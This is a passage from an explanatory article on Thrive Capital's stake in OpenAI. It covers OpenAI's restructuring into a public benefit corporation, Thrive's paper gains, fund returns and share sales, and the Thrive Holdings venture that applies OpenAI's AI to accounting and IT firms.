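OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control altogether. Fortune reported in 2025 that more than 30 critics, including nine former employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI dropped this part of the plan in May 2025, and on October 28 it completed a revised version that made the business a public benefit corporation.

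The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft received 27%, leaving 47% for employees and all the other investors. Thrive's share is not public. Its purchases with known prices would have come to about 1% by then, after dilution, if the conversion did not change the proportions. If Thrive had bought all the shares in the $1 billion tender of 2023, they would add about another 1%. Its undisclosed purchases of 2025 would add more.

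Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, testified that it still controls the business despite its minority stake, according to California Insider. The foundation does not need a majority of the shares for this because, as OpenAI's lawyers had told California, it would be able to dismiss the company's directors. None of the eight foundation directors GeekWire listed in May 2026 is from Thrive. The former employee quoted by Obsolete calls most of the board Altman loyalists. If so, the right to dismiss directors would protect the mission less than it appears to.

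The directors' legal duties also changed. Under the old operating agreement, the duty to OpenAI's mission took precedence over profit. Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Suppose a product would earn $5 billion but the directors thought it would harm the mission. The old agreement required them to give up the money, while the general Delaware rule lets them weigh it against the harm. Legal scholars had found no case in which a court held a public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its stated purpose.

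OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' profits. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and so hardly a constraint. The change mattered more to newer investors such as Thrive, whose possible gains under the old structure were much smaller. The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with everyone else's.

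### Did investors' money weaken the nonprofit?

Critics argue that OpenAI gave up legal protections to satisfy the people financing it. *Not For Private Gain*, the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, found that the revised plan still endangered five of six safeguards and removed the sixth, the profit caps. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid witness for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in deals in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return.

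In OpenAI's defense, Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had written to California that many potential investors turned down recent rounds because of its unusual governance. At trial, they noted that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked Schizer what part of the mission it could not afford. He answered that a more careful board could have had more money. Campbell questioned whether OpenAI needed so much money, testifying that the mission did not necessarily require so much computing power. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI.

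In May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and SoftBank's finance chief said that for his company "nothing has really changed". Investors of that size evidently did not need the nonprofit removed from control, so OpenAI's first plan went further than its fundraising required. Critics conclude from the same remark that investors were content because the control that remained would not cost them much. OpenAI's case is strongest for removing the profit caps, since few investors would put in tens of billions of dollars at a high valuation with a low limit on their returns. It has a weaker case for giving up the mission's legal priority over profit.

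### OpenAI's rivals and Kushner's one-team policy

OpenAI also asked the investors in the 2024 round not to finance its competitors. The Verge's article, as copied by Techyes, names Anthropic and Musk's xAI as examples and mentions no penalty for ignoring the request.

Thrive had little reason to object to a rule against backing OpenAI's rivals, because Kushner says he follows one anyway. "We decide what team we're going to play on," he told Bloomberg in the article carried by Advisor Perspectives, and he described the commitment as "Ride or die." The rule is valuable to OpenAI because Thrive sees OpenAI's internal figures, and an investor that also owned part of Anthropic would have a reason to use or share them. By February 2026 many other firms were backing both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Bloomberg named Thrive as an exception.

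In August 2026 Thrive disclosed about $215 million of Amazon shares, according to *Joshua Kushner's Thrive Capital Discloses $215 Million Amazon Stake* (Stanciuc, 2026). The purchase can look like a breach because Amazon has repeatedly financed Anthropic and agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion more, but Amazon also owns close to 5% of OpenAI. Thrive was selling some of its OpenAI stock the week of the disclosure, and Stanciuc suggests it was swapping private OpenAI shares for public shares in a company that owns part of OpenAI.

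The numbers do not support that reading. Amazon was worth about $3 trillion, so Thrive had bought about 0.007% of it. At OpenAI's March valuation, Thrive's share of Amazon's OpenAI stake was worth roughly $3 million. If Amazon's Anthropic stake were worth $100 billion, Thrive's share of that would be about $7 million. Buying Amazon stock from other shareholders also gives Anthropic no new money. The purchase is consistent with OpenAI's request, though less so with "ride or die".

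SpaceX is a harder case. Thrive already owned its shares before Musk launched xAI in 2023, so it did not choose to back an OpenAI competitor. But SpaceX's merger with xAI, years after Thrive bought the shares, made Thrive a part-owner of one of the two companies named in the reports of OpenAI's request. Unlike Amazon, SpaceX now develops competing AI models itself. To follow Kushner's rule strictly, Thrive would have to sell one of its most important and successful investments.

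## What has Thrive gained and risked by tying itself to OpenAI?

Thrive's OpenAI shares are worth several times what it paid for them, but almost all of the gain was still unrealized in August 2026. The shares bought at known prices cost $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion and would have been worth roughly $9 billion to $10.5 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. This estimate accounts for dilution from later funding rounds but not from other sources. Outside investors in Thrive's special purpose vehicles also own part of the holding.

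Besides gaining shares in OpenAI, Thrive has found it easier to raise money because of its results, including a $10 billion fund. It earns fees on that fund whatever happens to OpenAI. Its limited partners bear most of the financial risk.

### Paper gains and cash

In an investor letter that August, which Bloomberg obtained, Kushner valued a $516 million early-stage fund from 2022 at more than $3.7 billion. The Next Web attributes most of the rise to OpenAI and SpaceX. If that fund had made the whole OpenAI purchase of early 2023, those shares alone would have accounted for about $2.7 billion. But *VC RETURNS REVEALED* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that Thrive's 2022 growth fund also owns OpenAI shares, so the split is unknown.

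Renbarger and colleagues report that Kushner marked a 2022 fund, apparently the same one, at 10.5 times "gross", but $3.7 billion is only about seven times $516 million. Fees and Thrive's share of the profit could explain the difference, because a gross multiple is calculated before either is deducted. If the fund invested $440 million in companies and spent the rest on fees, for example, the investments would be worth $4.6 billion at 10.5 times. After Thrive took a 20% share of the profit, limited partners would have about $3.8 billion.

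These values are estimates, usually based on the price at which someone last bought shares in each company. Limited partners can't spend estimated gains, so they also look at distributions to paid-in capital, or DPI, which is the cash a fund has paid out divided by the cash its investors put in. *SCOOP* (Newcomer, 2026) includes slides from a Thrive pitch deck that list the 2016 fund's DPI as 2.4 by June 2025, meaning the fund had paid out $2.40 for every dollar investors put in.

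No later fund has returned meaningful cash, according to Renbarger and colleagues, who report that Thrive had paid investors a total of $4.3 billion by June 2025. Kushner reported more than $1 billion in payments over the latest 12 months, according to Internetua's Ukrainian summary of his letter, *Засновник Thrive Capital застеріг венчурних інвесторів від ейфорії навколо ШІ* (2026). Together that is about $5.3 billion, or 43% of the $12.3 billion Thrive had raised by late 2024.

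Much of this cash came from 2021, when technology shares were near their peak. Thrive sold its holdings in 15 companies that year, including the lender Affirm and the insurer Lemonade, and returned almost 70% of all the capital it had ever drawn from investors, according to the Financial Times profile carried by Today in the Markets. Many limited partners reinvested the money in Thrive's next funds. Thrive made these well-timed sales before it invested in OpenAI.

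The University of Texas system is one of the few limited partners whose venture returns are public. In 2023 its records showed a 31% write-down of its Thrive investment, which Shontell attributes to falling shares in Carvana, a used-car seller, and Robinhood, a trading app, rather than to OpenAI. *VC Returns Revealed* (Renbarger, 2025) found that by November 2024 Thrive's funds had substantially outperformed the system's other venture funds over three years. A year later Thrive's 2022 early-stage fund had an internal rate of return of just over 126%, the highest Renbarger had seen for a venture fund in such disclosures. She credits OpenAI, Cursor and Base Power, a home battery company.

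An internal rate of return is the yearly growth rate that would turn the money invested into its current value, so a quick markup makes it very high. If a fund invests $100 million and values it at $226 million a year later, the rate is 126%. If the value then stays at $226 million for four more years, the rate falls below 18%. Kushner reported a rate of 41% a year before fees and 33% after fees across all of Thrive's funds.

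The 2023 write-down also shows that losses can appear sooner in listed shares than in private ones. Carvana's price changed every trading day, so Thrive's investors soon saw the loss. OpenAI's shares can stay valued at the last funding round's price for months, even if buyers would no longer pay it. In a more recent example, SpaceX's listed shares fell quickly and substantially after June 30, the cut-off date for the figures in Kushner's letter. In August, part of Thrive's SpaceX stake was still under a lock-up, an agreement that stops early holders from selling for a time after a listing.

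### The sale of OpenAI shares

Kushner disclosed in the same letter that Thrive was selling part of its OpenAI stake. The size, price and buyer are not public. Selling a tenth of what Thrive bought at known prices would have brought in about $1 billion at the March valuation.

Selling shares reduces the harm a fall in OpenAI's value could do to Thrive, and it provides cash to limited partners who have waited years for it. But Thrive misses any later gains on the shares it sells. Shares sold at the March price would have been worth about 45% more at the November 2026 valuation.

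Thrive has bought more listed shares, which it can sell on any trading day. Besides the $215 million of Amazon stock, it put about $100 million into the e-commerce company Shopify in 2026, according to Stanciuc. Kushner says Thrive does this because studying public companies improves its judgement of private ones. The two purchases total about half a percent of the $60 billion he says Thrive manages, so they barely change its dependence on private companies.

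A listing would not automatically give limited partners cash either. Thrive kept some of its Robinhood shares after that company went public, and by late 2023 they had lost significant value. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, another New York firm, has said limited partners should fire venture capitalists who hold public shares too long. A Thrive spokeswoman told Shontell that the firm knows these companies well and weighs each case, and that it "will not get every decision right."

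### Can such large purchases earn venture returns?

One large American limited partner declined to invest in Thrive's recent funds because he could not see how a purchase like OpenAI would earn the returns venture investors expect. He complained to the Financial Times in 2024 that Thrive kept adding "very expensive inventory" without selling any of its existing holdings.

He was probably wrong about the size of the gain. The shares Thrive bought in October 2024, at a $157 billion valuation, had risen nearly sixfold in value by November 2026, after dilution from funding rounds. Few billion-dollar venture investments can have grown that much in two years. His complaint about selling has held up better, since Thrive disclosed its first known sale of OpenAI stock almost two years later.

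A partner at a Silicon Valley firm compared Thrive to an exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that investors can buy and sell like a single stock. Thrive resembles one in that it buys large stakes in companies that are already well known. But unlike investors in most such funds, Thrive's limited partners aren't protected by wide diversification or the ability to leave on any trading day.

Hankes's case against diversification depends on knowing a company well, and Thrive can follow OpenAI's usage and sales. But those figures didn't help Thrive foresee or guard against the board's sudden dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which nearly destroyed OpenAI.

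Andrew Golden, who used to run Princeton's endowment, accepts that the commitment to OpenAI is risky but points out that investors once bought Facebook shares at unprecedented valuations. Facebook shows that a record price isn't necessarily too high, but Golden chose the example knowing how well it turned out. He is also sympathetic to Thrive, as an early mentor to Kushner who invested in every Thrive fund up to 2023 and called the returns "phenomenal".

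The risk of loss for Thrive's investors depends heavily on when their fund bought OpenAI shares. The shares bought in October 2024 would be worth less than Thrive paid only if OpenAI's valuation fell from $1.25 trillion to below about $214 billion, a drop of 83%. The shares bought in March 2026 would fall below their purchase price after a drop of about 31%. Limited partners who invested only in the newest fund could therefore lose money in a downturn that still left the older funds with excellent results.

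Thrive's managers are better protected. Several venture investors and limited partners told the Financial Times that growing assets and a shortage of stock market listings had turned the biggest firms into "fee machines", because firms collect annual fees even when their funds make no profit.

### Kushner's warning and the autumn of 2026

In February 2026 Kushner told Bloomberg that the winners of the AI boom would "be bigger than we can ever imagine", a remark repeated in *Thrive raises $10B for new fund, its largest yet*. He was more cautious in his August letter, which warned investors not to let excitement replace discipline, though he still thought the opportunity hard to overstate. He wrote that fast growth does not always make a company exceptional, and that even an exceptional company can be too expensive to be a good investment.

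The two statements are compatible, and selling some OpenAI shares is consistent with the second. The warning is harder to reconcile with the March 2026 round, in which Thrive bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $852 billion. Kushner would have to believe that the price was still low for what OpenAI could become.

That autumn, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI cuts its funding round target to $20bn, FT reports*. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell. The lower valuation was still well above March's, so Thrive's paper gain grew despite weaker demand.

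In early October, Thrive was in talks to invest, according to a one-line Eastmoney wire item, *OpenAI已与Thrive、Andreessen Horowitz进行融资谈判* (2026). By the end of the month, the Financial Times had named several firms that planned to take part, including Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Thrive. Thrive may have stayed out or been too small a participant to mention.

OpenAI now plans to list its shares in 2027. Renbarger and colleagues expect that even a delayed listing would probably earn billions for Thrive's limited partners. At the same sale price, though, a longer wait means a lower annual return. A sixfold gain is about 145% a year over two years, but 82% a year over three. A lock-up would delay the sale by several more months.

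### How Thrive Holdings works

Kushner has extended the partnership beyond owning OpenAI shares through Thrive Holdings, which he spun out of Thrive Capital in 2025 to buy service businesses. It began with about $1 billion from Thrive Capital's institutional backers and owned more than 70 businesses by August 2026.

Thrive Holdings typically starts by buying a controlling stake in a company that has bought smaller firms. The previous owners keep a meaningful share, according to PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2B to Buy and Rewire Firms With AI* (2026). Thrive Holdings then places engineers in the business to study the staff's work and build tools for the most time-consuming tasks. OpenAI contributes its own engineers and models. Thrive Holdings keeps its stake afterwards, so it receives a share of any extra profit.

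Owning a business might be more attractive than selling it software. Suppose an accounting firm has $10 million of revenue and $8 million of costs. If AI lets the same staff handle 10% more work, revenue rises to $11 million and profit from $2 million to $3 million, before the cost of the tools. A software supplier might collect a small fee. An owner gets most of the extra $1 million, but also bears the loss if the tools fail or clients leave.

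*Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* (Dina, 2026) reports that Current, the accounting group, has more than 50 firms and over 2,000 professionals. Shield, the IT group, has around 20 companies. Thrive Holdings had 35 engineers in August, about one for every two businesses. It can't build each firm its own system, so the plan depends on tools that work in many firms with little alteration.

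The company claims that Current's AI agents have processed more than 7,000 tax returns at 98% accuracy and cut preparation time by over 30%. It also claims that Shield resolves help desk requests 36 times faster and that agents handle half of them without human help. Dina points out that all the performance figures he cites come from Thrive, are unaudited and have no published baseline.

The 98% accuracy figure could refer to whole returns or to individual entries. If 98% of returns had no mistakes, about 140 of the 7,000 were wrong. If the software filled in 98% of entries correctly, a return with 100 entries would contain two mistakes on average, and only about 13% of such returns would have none if mistakes were independent. An accountant would then have to check nearly every return closely. The trial is also small so far, at about three and a half returns per professional.

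Investors have nevertheless valued the business highly. In August 2026, Thrive Holdings raised more than $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in a round led by SoftBank, D1 Capital Partners and Altimeter. It was the company's first money from outside Thrive's own backers, as The Information reported during the negotiations. If the $12 billion includes the new cash, investors valued the existing business at about $10 billion, roughly ten times its initial funding. This is another large paper gain, and it rests partly on results that only Thrive has measured.

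### OpenAI's stake and the charge of circular dealing

OpenAI received a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025. In exchange, OpenAI places engineers and models in the companies Thrive Holdings owns, according to Catenaa, a small news site. The reports don't give the size of the stake, and it is unclear how much Thrive Holdings also pays OpenAI in cash.

The arrangement could be criticized as circular dealing, in which connected companies create business for one another and so look more successful than they are. Thrive Capital's funds own part of OpenAI, which owns part of Thrive Holdings. Thrive Holdings is also a customer for OpenAI's technology. SoftBank, D1 and Altimeter, which led the August round, have also invested in OpenAI. Each of them benefits if Thrive Holdings appears to prove that ordinary businesses will profit from AI.

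Thrive would gain little by using its service firms to inflate OpenAI's revenue, which is the simplest version of the charge against it. Suppose the firms paid OpenAI $10 million a year for services they didn't need, and investors valued OpenAI at 25 times its revenue. OpenAI's valuation would rise by $250 million, but a holder of 1% would gain only $2.5 million. Thrive Holdings would lose $10 million of profit every year, and its valuation would probably fall by much more than $10 million.

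Hidden costs are a more serious problem. If OpenAI supplies engineers to an accounting firm in return for shares, the firm's expenses may not include the full cost of their work. Its profit would then look higher than that of a competitor that paid for the same help. To judge whether the method is profitable, outsiders would need to know the market price of OpenAI's work.

The defence of this arrangement is that shared ownership gives everyone a reason to make the tools work. A supplier that charges by use earns more when customers use more, even if they get little from it, whereas OpenAI's stake gains value only if the service firms do. OpenAI's engineers also learn how accountants and help desks operate, which could improve the products it sells elsewhere. SoftBank and the other new investors will also lose their money if the profits never come.

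This is a good answer to doubts about effort, but it doesn't settle whether Thrive Holdings would choose a competitor's model if that were cheaper or better. The freedom to switch matters because AI might become a commodity, a risk Altman described to Kushner in 2022, with competitors copying each advance and destroying OpenAI's profits. Thrive's OpenAI shares would then lose much of their value, while its accounting and IT firms could buy AI cheaply from anyone. Thrive Holdings could offset part of the loss only if its ties to OpenAI did not stop it from buying elsewhere.
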